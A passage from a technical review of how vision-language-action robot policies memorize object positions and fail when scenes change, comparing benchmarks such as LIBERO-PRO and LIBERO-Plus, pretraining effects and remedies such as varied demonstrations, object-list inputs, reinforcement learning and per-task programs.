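The penalty adds no demonstrations, so the pretrained encoder must already have contained useful information that unrestricted fine-tuning damaged. Similarly, *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) took a policy trained on 117 LIBERO tasks and fine-tuned it on one more. The policy improved on the new task, got worse at the old ones, and did much worse when objects moved or the background changed. The paper attributes this to overfitting to the small dataset and assumes that the original policy could handle such changes. That assumption is uncertain because LIBERO's demonstrations are narrow.

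Fine-tuning can't explain everything, though. A version of π0.5 trained on the much larger DROID dataset passed 18 of 20 trials on each of the two new-instruction tests in the table. But when Huang and colleagues asked it for the left of two cups, it succeeded in 11 of 20 trials and seemed to switch between the cups at random. LIBERO fine-tuning also can't explain why name attention in π0 and π0-FAST doesn't follow moved objects, since *Seeing Is Not Reaching* found the same fault in their base models.

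*When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating the two stages. The team fine-tuned several models on the same data and varied the earlier training. Each of two tasks had its own viewpoint in LIBERO, or its own background colour in RoboTwin. The table shows the percentage results with these pairings swapped, averaged over three training runs.

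| Model | LIBERO, shortcut | LIBERO, success | RoboTwin, shortcut | RoboTwin, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| SmolVLA without robot pretraining | 17 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| SmolVLA with an older vision-language model | 45 | 4 | 100 | 0 |
| π0 | 99 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The first two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether the part that generates movements had already been trained on robot data. In RoboTwin, that training cut the shortcut rate from 100% to zero. The LIBERO difference is less certain because the 17% rate varied widely between runs. Robot pretraining doesn't always prevent the shortcut, since π0 and π0.5 were also pretrained on robot data and took it almost every time.

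Gerigk and colleagues also tracked how much a policy's internal state depended on the instruction relative to the viewpoint. For both SmolVLA and π0, robot pretraining increased this relative dependence on the instruction at the start of fine-tuning. During ordinary fine-tuning, it rose too little or fell, as expected when the viewpoint already predicts the task.

Both stages therefore contribute to the shortcuts. Narrow fine-tuning data leave several rules with about the same loss, and pretraining influences which of them the network learns. That influence depends on the cue. SmolVLA ignored the viewpoint and background in these two simulations, but on a real robot it took the shortcut in 27.5% of trials when cup colour and background both predicted the task. In the earlier gripper tests on LIBERO-Object, it mostly followed the scene. Even in the simulations where it avoided the shortcut,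 it failed at least 90% of the trials with exchanged pairings.

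## Do larger models and broader pretraining prevent it?

A vision-language model trained on internet pictures can recognize a ketchup bottle almost anywhere, and much of the case for VLAs depends on the hope that a policy built on such a model will also reach for the bottle anywhere. The failures in LIBERO don't show whether larger models or broader pretraining would help, because the policies there learned their final tasks from narrow demonstrations, and few of the experiments varied the pretraining or the size of the model.

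### Near the right object, but no success

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Intention to Execution*, built a test called INT-ACT to find out how much of a vision-language model's ability reaches the robot. They started from four tasks for a simulated WidowX arm, such as putting a carrot on a plate, and expanded them to 50 in three ways:

- Objects: the arm handles things that are missing from the fine-tuning data, such as a keyboard, or familiar things in new combinations.
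- Language: the instruction uses a rarer verb, adds a negation, or describes the object instead of naming it.
- Vision and language together: irrelevant objects stand on the table, or the instruction requires common sense ("rabbit's favorite vegetables" for the carrot).

INT-ACT measures intention separately from execution. It counts the intention as correct if the gripper comes within 5 cm of the right object at any moment, even if the grasp then fails. The table gives percentages, with 72 trials per task.

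| Model | Intention, original tasks | Success, original tasks | Intention, whole suite | Grasp, whole suite | Success, whole suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, pretrained on robot data | 99.0 | 47.6 | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
| π0, no earlier robot data | 100 | 68.1 | 89.5 | 66.7 | 48.9 |
| Magma | 96.5 | 29.2 | 85.4 | 46.5 | 21.6 |
| SpatialVLA | 100 | 39.6 | 69.6 | 41.3 | 21.5 |
| Octo Base | 74.7 | 8.3 | 41.5 | 14.1 | 2.4 |

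Fang and colleagues conclude that the vision-language model gives a policy good intentions, which it often fails to carry out in unfamiliar conditions. But unfamiliar conditions can't be the main cause of the gap between intention and success, because for the robot-pretrained π0, Magma and SpatialVLA that gap is about as large on the original tasks as on the whole suite, or larger. These policies were poor at grasping and placing even on the original tasks.

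The intention measure is also easy to satisfy, because the original scenes contain only the object to be moved and its destination. When a scene had extra objects and the instruction required common sense, the robot-pretrained π0 came near the right object in only 38.9% of trials. All the policies often went for the wrong object when an orange was next to the orange juice.

Another result suggests that how well these policies reach for an object depends on where they have to put it. The robot-pretrained π0 came near a Coke can in every trial when it had to put the can on a plate, but in only 78% of trials when the destination for the same can was a small baking dish. Its grasp rate fell from 90% to 57%.

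INT-ACT has no swap test, and the two π0 models learned from BridgeV2, a large collection of robot demonstrations, rather than from 50 nearly identical demonstrations per task as in LIBERO. Their high intention rates therefore don't contradict the empty grasps in LIBERO.

### Policies with and without pretraining

Octo rarely finds the right object. This may be because it has no vision-language model, but it also has only 93 million parameters and, unlike π0, was not fine-tuned on BridgeV2. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *VLM4VLA*, using one recipe to turn many vision-language models into policies while adding less than 1% new parameters. Pretrained models consistently did better than models trained from scratch. However, a model's general ability was a poor predictor of how well it worked as a policy, and extra training in skills such as pointing at objects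 or estimating depth didn't reliably help.

*StarVLA-α* (2026) also found that, under a fixed training recipe, policies that started from random weights did much worse than those that started from pretrained ones, although in this study stronger vision-language models generally made better policies. Both studies show that pretraining helps a policy learn its tasks, but they are weaker evidence about whether it stops the policy from memorizing places.

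High scores on some LIBERO tasks don't require a pretrained backbone. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, built a policy on the video-generation model Wan2.2-5B, then repeated the training with random weights in that model. Average LIBERO success fell from about 97.5% to 84.4% or 71.2%, depending on a secondary training target, but on LIBERO-Object the policy still succeeded in 95 to 98% of trials. The policy's text encoder, image compressor and movement generator kept their pretrained weights. Yu and colleagues tested the random version only on ordinary LIBERO.

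They did test policies with two other backbones on LIBERO-Plus: Qwen3.5-2B, a vision-language model, and DINOv2-L, which was trained on images without text. Neither policy was pretrained on robot data. The table gives success rates in percent on 1,506 of the benchmark's tasks, with one trial per task.

| Change | Qwen3.5-2B | DINOv2-L |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 80.0 | 37.9 |
| Starting pose | 68.0 | 33.0 |
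| Image noise | 93.0 | 78.3 |
| Layout | 75.5 | 72.7 |
| Lighting | 92.5 | 87.0 |
| Instruction | 72.5 | 86.5 |
| Background | 54.8 | 85.5 |
| All | 77.0 | 68.3 |

The vision-language backbone did much better than the DINOv2 backbone with new cameras and starting poses, and much worse with new backgrounds. Their layout scores differ by only six tasks out of 220, even though the DINOv2 backbone never receives the instruction, so its image tokens can't single out the named object. The layout score combines results for added objects and moved objects, which may hide a difference. The models also differ in size (2 billion versus 304 million parameters) and in how the instruction reaches the movement generator, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining.

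The evidence on robot pretraining is mixed. In INT-ACT, a π0 model initialized from PaliGemma and trained only on BridgeV2 beat the version with broad robot pretraining by 18.5 points. The pretrained version pads each movement from 7 numbers to 32 with zeros, which may explain part of the gap, since Fang and colleagues found that leaving out the padding improved performance. But Gerigk and colleagues found that robot pretraining removed SmolVLA's background shortcut in one simulator.

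### What robot training does to the backbone

Robot training can damage the abilities the backbone was chosen for. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) measured this with POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about which objects appear in a picture. Training on robot data alone reduced Qwen3-VL's score from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would get about half of the answers right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. The network may still be able to detect the objects, however. In π0.5, attention from an object's name still follows the object when it moves.

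Fang and colleagues found a similar loss in behaviour. PaliGemma could identify the vegetable that the rabbit instruction referred to, but the robot-pretrained π0 often went for the wrong object in that scene. Training π0 on reworded instructions helped on some tasks, but its success rate still fell from 55.2% to 33.0% when the instruction contained a negation.

The usual remedy is co-training, which mixes picture questions or captions into the robot data so that the model doesn't lose its old skills. *Actions as Language* (2025) calls it the most common effective strategy but argues that it does not remove the mismatch between the two kinds of data, and that finding a good mixture takes a lot of resources. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) adds that anyone who later fine-tunes the policy has to store and train on the extra data too. In *TwinBrainVLA*'s test, an equal mixture of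 the two kinds of data did not prevent this loss.

Co-training can have limited benefit for control, as it did for Magma. In INT-ACT, Magma kept 93% of its successes when the instruction used different verbs, more than the other VLAs. It kept only about half when the instruction contained a negation, while the version of π0 without earlier robot data kept 62%.

Freezing the backbone would preserve its abilities, but Zhang and colleagues found that freezing parts of it made the policies much worse, especially when they froze the vision encoder. Training the encoder on information about robot movements before freezing it helped. The pretrained encoder therefore seems to lack something that control requires. This is compatible with the gains in *Breaking Lock-In*, because the penalty there still let π0.5's encoder change a little.

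### Learning from what happens next

World-action models, which predict future images as well as movements, are pretrained differently, usually to generate images or video. Researchers hope that a network that can predict a moving scene will depend less on memorized motions.

Yu and colleagues separated the backbone from the prediction task. Their method, called JAM (Just Action Model), doesn't generate pictures. It adds a second penalty to the usual one for wrong movements:

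L = L_action + λ L_foresight

For the second term, a small extra network uses the current image to predict how a frozen network would encode a later one, such as the image 16 steps ahead. If p is the predicted code for an image patch and g is the actual code, the penalty is the average of 1 − cos(p, g), which is zero when the two codes point in the same direction. The extra network is discarded after training, so it adds no computation on the robot. The table gives success rates, in percent, on the same 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks.

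| Backbone | Movements only | With image or video generation | With JAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-5B (video generation) | 45.6 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Ovis-U1 (image editing) | 61.4 | 65.3 | 79.9 |
| DINOv2-L (images only) | 68.3 | – | 70.4 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (vision and language) | 77.0 | – | 81.1 |

Predicting the future helped every backbone, but a backbone that could already generate video gave no advantage. Ovis-U1 scored 69.7% when it predicted the code of the current image instead of the future one, so about half of JAM's gain over training on movements alone depends on the future image. The best figures are probably a little high, because Yu and colleagues tried several kinds of target code for the two generative backbones and highlight the one that scored best on this test.

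For Qwen3.5-2B, JAM raised the layout score from 75.5% to 84.5% and the background score from 54.8% to 81.7%, but lowered the starting-pose score from 68.0% to 61.4%. Yu and colleagues report no swap test, so we can't tell how much of the layout gain comes from finding moved targets.

The design of the policy can matter as much as its pretraining. *Faster-WAM* (2026) also starts from Wan2.2-5B but relies more on the video model and less on the part that generates movements. It scores 78.3% on LIBERO-Plus, 26.8 points more than Fast-WAM, the video-generating policy in the first row of the table, though the two score about the same on ordinary LIBERO. *Robust-WAM* (2026) raised Fast-WAM from 49.7% to 58.9% with another change to the training. Fast-WAM's score ranges from 49.7% to 55.3% between papers, so small differences between scores from different papers mean little.

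The highest totals are now slightly above π0.5's 85.7%. *Flex-π* (2026) reports 88.6% on all 10,030 tasks, and *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% without large-scale robot pretraining. *ΔWAM* cautions that its method doesn't by itself solve new viewpoints or large rearrangements of the scene. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) tested four ways of predicting the future, and the best scored 4.4 points higher than a matched policy that only predicts movements.

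### Reasoning models that control the arm

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, dropped the demonstrations and used Qwen3.8-27B, a general model. In each round, the model receives the camera images and the arm's state, writes out its reasoning, and then outputs how far the hand should move and turn. Ordinary control software carries out the movement, and the model receives the result.

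The model learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with a reward. It attempted each starting situation eight times, with a reward R of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each attempt then got the score

A = (R − mean of the eight) / (their standard deviation + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the text and movements of attempts with positive scores more likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

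The model's success rate in LIBERO trials was 1.6% before this training and 74.4% afterwards. The table compares the model with π0.5, in percent, using π0.5 figures from earlier publications.

| Test | π0.5 | Trained reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIBERO | 96.9 | 74.4 |
| LIBERO-Plus | 85.7 | 62.2 |
| LIBERO-PRO, swapped positions | 20.8 | 57.5 |
| LIBERO-PRO, new task in the same scene | 0.75 | 57.4 |
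| LIBERO-PRO, reworded instruction | 95.8 | 73.3 |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects with a new look | 96.0 | 60.2 |

After a swap, the reasoning model keeps 77% of its ordinary success rate and π0.5 keeps 21%. The reasoning model loses more when objects look different, as expected for a policy that has to recognize them. This contrast does not appear on LIBERO-Plus, where both models lose 11 or 12 points.

The new-task comparison exaggerates the difference. Tang and colleagues attribute π0.5's score of 0.75% to the model repeating the trained task, but π0.5 may have received the old instruction in those trials. When *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested π0.5 with the new instruction on three of the suites, it scored 29.6%, still well below the reasoning model's 57.4%.

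It is unclear why the reasoning model memorizes less. Reward alone doesn't rule out memorization, because a model that went to the usual place would also have succeeded in the training scenes. Tang and colleagues suggest that the model may memorize less because it reasons about the task instead of imitating demonstrations. Cutting its reasoning to about a quarter of the usual length lowered its LIBERO score to 21.9%, so it does depend on the reasoning. The training caused no measurable loss on nine tests of reasoning, coding and vision, with an average change of −0.15 points.

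The model is slow, taking about 4.3 seconds per round of reasoning even on very fast hardware. A third of its LIBERO-Long trials ended because it ran out of room for text and images. Its LIBERO-Plus score fell 36.5 points with new starting poses, so it still shares at least one weakness with the VLAs.

### How much does size matter?

In the few comparisons that change little besides size, larger backbones made almost no difference. Yu and colleagues' policies that use the same weights for seeing and acting scored 79.6% on LIBERO-Plus with a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and 80.7% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Enlarging DINOv2 from 87 million to 304 million parameters raised the score from 68.2% to 70.4%. With one trial per task, chance could produce differences this small. Size is also a poor guide to robustness across model families, since Singh and Kanjilal's small RageVLA policy outscores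 larger ones when objects move.

The improvement from π0 to π0.5 is the best sign that broader pretraining helps. The LIBERO-Plus score rose from 53.6% to 85.7%, and the average on the swap test rose from zero to about 21%. But π0.5 has a changed architecture as well as more diverse data, and no published comparison separates their effects. The robustness of π0.5 also depends on its inputs. It scores 75.4% with a moved camera in the results that *Faster-WAM* cites, while Huang and colleagues' version, with the wrist camera masked, scored 16.8%.

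Much larger general models can operate the arm without any LIBERO demonstrations from the experimenters. Tang and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 80.6% of ordinary LIBERO trials at its highest reasoning effort and 49.3% at medium effort, but they report no LIBERO-PRO scores for it. Their own 27-billion-parameter model did well after swaps, but it differs from π0.5 in size, reasoning and training method. Fine-tuning the 27-billion-parameter model on LIBERO's demonstrations and repeating the swap test would show whether its size and general knowledge are enough to prevent the shortcut.

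## Which changes to data, inputs or training reduce the problem?

Narrow demonstrations let a policy memorize places, so the most direct remedy is to vary the scenes it learns from. Fei and colleagues used their own perturbations to generate more than 20,000 successful trials in altered scenes. They then trained OpenVLA-OFT on these trials for 100,000 steps, starting from the version that covers all four LIBERO suites. The table gives success rates on LIBERO-Plus, in percent.

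| Change | Varied in the new data? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Yes | 55.6 | 92.8 |
| Image noise | Yes | 78.6 | 89.3 |
| Layout | Extra objects only | 68.7 | 77.6 |
| Starting pose | No | 21.7 | 30.3 |
| Instruction | Yes | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Background | Yes | 91.0 | 93.9 |
| Lighting | Yes | 92.7 | 94.9 |
| All | – | 67.9 | 79.5 |

Given the number of tasks for each factor, the camera trials supply about half of the total gain of 11.6 points.

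Most of the improvement is on factors that the new data varied. Fei and colleagues kept the test scenes out of training by using different textures, extra objects and noise settings, and camera positions 5 degrees away from the tested ones. But 5 degrees is a small difference in viewpoint. The 92.8% result shows that OpenVLA-OFT can learn to work from a known range of viewpoints, but it is weak evidence about viewpoints outside that range.

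Starting pose is the only factor that the new data left out entirely, and the success rate with new starting poses was just 30.3%. The standard OpenVLA-OFT, which uses a separate model for each suite, scored 31.9% without this training. Training on new cameras and textures evidently did little to help with new starting poses.

Fei and colleagues made each training example by replaying the recorded commands of a LIBERO demonstration in an altered scene and keeping the result if the task still succeeded. This works for a new viewpoint or wall colour, which leaves the correct movement unchanged. They left out scenes with moved targets, which require different movements, because automatically generated trajectories were not reliable enough. The targets in the new data therefore keep their original positions, and training on this data doesn't discourage the policy from memorizing those positions.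 The 9-point gain on layout may come entirely from the trials with extra objects.

### Demonstrations that move with the object

Singh and Kanjilal trained their policy, RageVLA, on demonstrations in which the movement changes along with the layout. They started from LIBERO's human demonstrations and generated new ones in five steps:

1. They cut a demonstration into phases, such as approaching, grasping, carrying and placing, and assign each phase to the object it acts on.
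2. They lay out the scene again. In about 70% of attempts, every object and fixture gets a random position and rotation, and the other attempts use smaller displacements.
3. They recompute the hand's path in each phase so that it stays the same relative to that phase's object.
4. They join the phases with interpolated movements and keep the recorded gripper commands.
5. They run the result in the simulator and discard it unless the task succeeds.

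The third step uses one formula. Let H be the hand's pose (its position and orientation) at some moment of the demonstration, O the object's original pose, and O′ its new one. The hand's new pose is

H′ = O′ O⁻¹ H

The product O⁻¹H is the hand's pose relative to the object, and multiplying by O′ gives the hand's new pose in the room. Suppose a bowl stands 40 cm in front of the robot, and the hand grips its rim 5 cm further forward. Someone moves the bowl to 30 cm in front and 20 cm to the left, and turns it a quarter turn anticlockwise. The turn changes the hand's offset from the bowl from 5 cm forward to 5 cm left, so the hand goes to 30 cm in front and 25 cm to the left, and makes the same quarter turn.

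The generator also moves tasks to LIBERO's other rooms and tables, and a language model wrote 20 paraphrases of each instruction. When an instruction identifies an object by its location, the generator moves objects only slightly so that the instruction stays true. Singh and Kanjilal made 132,610 training trajectories from 6,500 human demonstrations. Layouts and surfaces vary within every task, so a policy can infer much less about the task from them than it could from the viewpoints when Xing and colleagues filmed each task from its own angle.

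### A list of objects as input

RageVLA also receives the scene in a different form. A frozen vision network processes the image from the scene camera, and a small added network finds the objects and estimates their heights. The program then traces a line from the camera through each detected object and takes the point where the line reaches the estimated height as the object's position. This method finds 99.5% of the objects in images of unfamiliar layouts, with a median error of 0.27 cm.

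The movement generator then receives a list of each object's kind, position and rotation, a compact code for the wrist camera's view, the arm's own readings, and one vector each for the scene image and the instruction. The generator was trained from scratch, and the whole system has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5. The training program randomly hides each kind of input so that the policy doesn't depend on any one of them.

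RageVLA scores 72% overall on LIBERO-PRO, compared with 53% for π0.5, the best earlier VLA on the leaderboard. It averages 55% on moved objects and changed tasks together. The table shows percentages averaged over the four suites. The π0.5 figure for changed tasks comes from the informal re-run that used the correct instruction, and the others come from the leaderboard.

| Change | π0.5 | RageVLA |
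|---|---|---|
| New appearance of the object | 96 | 72 |
| Reworded instruction | 96 | 93 |
| Swapped positions | 21 | 59 |
| Changed task | 26 | 52 |
| New environment | 53 | 86 |

RageVLA's gains over π0.5 vary by task suite. In the swap test, RageVLA scores 94% on LIBERO-Object against π0.5's 17%, but 36% on LIBERO-Goal against π0.5's 38%. On changed tasks, it leads on LIBERO-Object (96% against 10%) and LIBERO-Long (42% against 18%) but trails by two points on LIBERO-Goal and LIBERO-Spatial. Memorized places do less harm in LIBERO-Goal when the request changes, so RageVLA has less to correct there.

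Singh and Kanjilal used no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but random placement can produce layouts much like the swapped ones. They therefore again trained on the factor being tested, though not on the test cases. Object appearance was the only factor they did not vary, and RageVLA does clearly worse than π0.5 on it, with its lowest score, 45%, on LIBERO-Long.

### False positions and correct images

A policy that scores well on moved objects might still be replaying memorized motions if its demonstrations were varied enough to cover the test layouts. To test for this, Singh and Kanjilal gave RageVLA a list in which each object had the position and rotation of the next one, while the camera images stayed correct. In other trials they removed an input. The table shows success rates on LIBERO-Object in percent, each from 200 trials.

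| Input | Usual layouts | Swapped layouts |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 96.5 | 96.5 |
| No object list | 96.5 | 69 |
| No wrist code | 94 | 78 |
| False positions on the list | 21.5 | 3 |

Putting false positions in RageVLA's list cut its success rate from 96.5% to 21.5% in the usual layouts, where a memorized motion would work best. The rate wouldn't have fallen if the policy ignored the list, so the list strongly influences its movements. Singh and Kanjilal conclude that RageVLA computes its actions from the list rather than recalling memorized motions.

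That conclusion goes slightly beyond the test results, which give success rates but not where the hand went. If the hand went to the false position, the policy was following the list. If it went somewhere else, the contradiction between the list and the images may have disrupted the policy, because its training had included missing inputs but never contradictory ones. Recording where the gripper first closed, as *Seeing Is Not Reaching* did for other policies, would distinguish the two cases.

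In trials without the list, RageVLA still succeeded in 69% of swapped layouts, while π0.5 succeeded in 19.5% in the same setup with all of its inputs. The varied demonstrations and the remaining inputs may therefore account for most of the improvement. We can't be sure, because the policy had the list during most of its training, and Singh and Kanjilal did not train a version without the list or one on the original demonstrations.

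Their evidence has other limits. Both authors work for the company ragento.ai, the results come from a single training run, and every test was in simulation. They trained the object-finding network on the simulator's exact labels, and it recognizes only LIBERO's objects. It also requires the scene camera's position, and LIBERO-PRO never moves that camera. Even in simulation, success falls to 49.5% when the target moves 28 cm along the y axis, although 20 of those 200 trials are impossible.

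### Separate inputs for "where" and "what"

RageVLA combines position inputs with varied data. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* changes mainly the inputs. Its policy, w²VLA, receives each instruction in two parts, such as "rotate by 90 degrees" (what to do) and "carrot" (where to do it). A frozen vision-language model compares the object's name with every patch of the image and produces a map of where the object probably is. If v_i is the code for patch i and e the code for the name, the patch's weight is

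m_i = exp(v_i · e / 0.05) / Σ_j exp(v_j · e / 0.05)

The small divisor sharpens the map, because a patch whose similarity to the name is 0.1 higher gets about 7.4 times the weight. The map adjusts the policy's internal state before the code for the skill does. The policy also receives ordinary image features, but training hides them half the time so the policy can't easily choose the skill from the object's appearance.

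The team tested the policy on a small real arm in four scenarios. In each scenario, people had demonstrated two skills, using one object for each skill. In one, the arm had learned to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back by 5 cm, and the team then asked it to rotate the banana. A trial earned one point for the right object, one for the right skill and one for completing the task.

| Policy | Familiar pairings (% of points) | Exchanged pairings (% of points) |
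|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 95.8 | 38.2 |
| OTTER | 93.8 | 30.6 |
| w²VLA | 95.1 | 91.7 |

OTTER is another policy with a frozen vision-language model. π0.5 and OTTER both scored about 33%, the score for a policy that picks the right object but does the wrong thing with it. Both usually went to the correct object and performed the skill people had demonstrated on it. This resembles the instruction shortcut, except that the object's name leads to a memorized skill rather than a memorized place. In the scenario where the team removed parts of the design, w²VLA's score on exchanged pairings fell from 94.4% to 58.3% without the hidden image features, and to 55.6% when the skill came before the location.

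LIBERO was harder because the frozen model could not locate the objects, some of which are little more than coloured boxes. On LIBERO-Object, the peak of its map missed the target in all 3,775 steps. The team therefore replaced the map with exact outlines of the relevant objects from the simulator, which no real robot would have.

With outlines marking the target objects, w²VLA scored 88.6% on ordinary LIBERO but only 67.3% with changed layouts. π0.5 scored 86.0% on those layouts without outlines. The outlines still marked the moved targets correctly, so the team attributes w²VLA's drop to movements that could not adapt to unfamiliar positions. Knowing where an object is doesn't help much if every demonstration reached for the same place. Singh and Kanjilal likewise argue that a position input is of little use without varied data, and w²VLA's layout score is the closest thing to a test of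 that claim.

Moving the camera reduced w²VLA's success rate to 9.8%, while OTTER, which uses the same frozen vision-language model but no explicit map, succeeded 49.1% of the time. w²VLA's map marks places in the image, so it relies on a fixed conversion from image positions to the robot's coordinates, and moving the camera breaks that conversion. On new starting poses, w²VLA succeeded 59.9% of the time, compared with 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT.

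### Trial and error after imitation

Reinforcement learning generates varied data in another way, because a policy acting on its own gets into situations that no demonstrator recorded. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation, using OpenVLA to put an object on a plate with a simulated WidowX arm.

The imitation version learned from 16,000 demonstrations by a motion planner, a program that computes a path to a known goal. Adding more, up to 64,000, brought no further gain. The other version learned from 140 demonstrations and then practised, with a reward of 0.1 for grasping and holding the right object and 1.0 for placing it. The training method, PPO, estimates for each action an advantage A, which measures how much better things went than expected. If r is the probability of the action under the new policy divided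 by its probability under the old one, PPO maximizes the average of

min( rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

For an action with a positive advantage, raising r beyond 1 + ε doesn't increase the objective any further, which keeps one batch of trials from changing the policy too much. The table shows success in percent, averaged over three runs. The last two columns give success as a share of each version's score in training conditions.

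| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement | Share kept, imitation | Share kept, reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1 | 93.8 | – | – |
| New object and plate positions | 56.8 | 80.7 | 73 | 86 |
| New starting pose | 33.9 | 79.7 | 43 | 85 |
| Object moved during the trial | 28.6 | 74.5 | 37 | 79 |
| Unfamiliar objects | 45.3 | 71.4 | 58 | 76 |
| New table surface | 71.9 | 84.4 | 92 | 90 |

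The practised policy handled new starting poses better than the imitating one, even though both trained from one fixed pose. Liu and colleagues point out that the arm reached a wider range of positions and orientations during practice than the planner's demonstrations cover. The practised policy also recovered from failed grasps, while the imitating one carried on regardless, probably because the planner's demonstrations contain no mistakes to recover from. On new table surfaces, both policies lost about the same share of their successes, so practice didn't make the policy more robust to that change.

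The objects in this study started at random places within a rectangle on the table, so policies were already penalized during training for memorizing one spot. LIBERO's scenes don't provide that penalty, because a reward doesn't discourage memorized positions if using them succeeds every time. RIPT-VLA, which is OpenVLA-OFT after further trial-and-error training on LIBERO, scored 68.4% on LIBERO-Plus in Fei and colleagues' tests, compared with 69.6% for OpenVLA-OFT itself. Both had a layout score of 74.2%, and their scores for new starting poses were nearly the same (31.2% and 31.9%).

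### A program for each task

*ASPIRE* (2026) has a language model write a program for each task and trains no network. The program calls ready-made tools for finding objects, choosing grasps and planning paths. According to *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), the model in the LIBERO-PRO tests was Claude Opus 4.6. It ran each program on 15 practice layouts, read a record of every tool call with camera images from before and after the call, and repaired the code. The finished program then ran on 50 new layouts.

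Averaged over moved objects and changed tasks, *ASPIRE* beat the strongest baseline by 77 points on LIBERO-Object, 42.5 on Spatial and 41.5 on Goal. Its programs look up the object's position on every run, so they don't return to a position memorized in training. The comparison with VLAs is loose, however, because the system wrote a separate program for each of the 30 tasks under each of the two changes, 60 in total, and debugged each one under the same change used to test it. It also receives depth measurements and object outlines. RAX, a later system, uses one program per task and adapted its programs on only 5 of 40 tasks.

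The cost recurs with every new task. Singh and Kanjilal cite about an hour of the model's time and $12 to $18 per task for the two most successful language models in *ASPIRE*'s comparison. At that price, 60 programs would cost roughly $700 to $1,100. A trained VLA needs no such preparation for a task it can already perform.

### Repairs, costs and losses

| Remedy | What it mainly repaired | What stayed weak | Main cost | Success on unperturbed tasks |
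|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Plus retraining | Camera, image noise | Starting pose | 20,000 generated trajectories, eight GPUs | Not reported |
| RageVLA | Moved objects, changed tasks | New appearance of objects | 132,610 generated trajectories, exact labels, known camera position | 96% |
| w²VLA | Familiar skills on other objects | Camera, layout | Two-part instructions, and exact outlines in LIBERO | 88.6% |
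| Reinforcement learning | Starting pose, moved objects | New surfaces | 42 hours on one GPU, a simulator that scores every trial | 93.8%, up from 78.1% |
| ASPIRE | Moved objects, changed tasks | – | About an hour and $12 to $18 per task | – |

The rows come from different simulators and tests, so they don't show which remedy works best. They suggest that a policy can become more robust without doing much worse on ordinary tasks. Pathway-Separated Guidance, which needs no training, lowered π0.5's ordinary LIBERO score by only 1.5 points, and training the policy to make the same movement from every view raised it by 3 points. w²VLA has the lowest ordinary score of the LIBERO policies here, but it has only 56 million parameters and no robot pretraining, so its separated inputs may not be the reason for the low score.

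## Do real robots fail in the same way?

Nearly all the failures described so far happened in simulators, which can make policies look either less or more reliable than they are. Rendered images differ from photographs, so a policy trained on real images may fail in simulation for reasons unrelated to the change being tested. A simulated arm may also respond differently to the same command. But simulators leave out much of what goes wrong on hardware, such as glare and slipping objects, so some failures may not appear in simulation.

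LIBERO may exaggerate how much policies trained on real data memorize places. Each object starts in nearly the same place in every LIBERO demonstration, while people who reset a real table by hand would probably vary the layout more.

### Checking a simulator against a real arm

In *REALM*, Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025) built a simulator for policies trained on real data to find out how well simulated results predict real ones. They adjusted the friction and inertia of the simulated joints until replayed commands moved the simulated arm much as they had moved the real one. Then they ran nearly 800 pairs of trials, each with one real and one simulated run, across three VLAs, seven tasks and five perturbations. They scored each trial from 0 to 1 by how far the robot progressed through the task. Real and simulated scores were strongly correlated and mostly close to equal.

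If the pairs were spread evenly over the models, tasks and conditions, each combination had only about six. The study is therefore better evidence that the simulator is accurate on average than that it correctly measures how much each perturbation hurts performance.

*MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between policies' results in simulation and in 752 real trials of picking up objects. The correlation was also positive for opening and closing things, but less certain because there were fewer real trials. This suggests that a good simulator can rank policies correctly, but neither result is about LIBERO's simulator.

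### Familiar words and objects in new pairings

In *Spa-Bench*, Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias (2026) ran all 2,892 trials on a real SO-101, a small, inexpensive robot arm. They tested whether a policy can turn a spatial description into the right action, for example by picking out the smallest object, the third from the left or the upside-down cup. People recorded 200 demonstrations for each of six kinds of task. The lighting and cameras stayed fixed, so the study doesn't measure the effect of changing them.

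The test scenes pair familiar words with familiar objects in new ways. For example, the training data includes the word "upside-down" in an instruction about a striped cup. It also includes a demonstration of someone moving an upside-down white cup, but with the instruction "Move a white cup into the bowl." In the test, an upright and an upside-down white cup are on the table, and the policy has to pick the upside-down one. The researchers then repeated some of these scenes with a direct instruction that required the same movement but no spatial judgement.

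The table gives success in percent, with 95% intervals in brackets. GR00T-N1.7 is the version whose language model stayed frozen during fine-tuning.

| Policy | Familiar pairings (120 trials) | New pairings (300 trials) | New pairings, matched scenes (120 trials) | Same scenes, direct instruction (120 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.7 | 67.5 (59–75) | 44.3 (39–50) | 41.7 (33–51) | 81.7 (74–88) |
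| π0.5 | 68.3 (60–76) | 40.7 (35–46) | 45.0 (36–54) | 83.3 (76–89) |
| MolmoAct2 | 73.3 (65–80) | 52.0 (46–58) | 60.8 (52–69) | 89.2 (82–94) |

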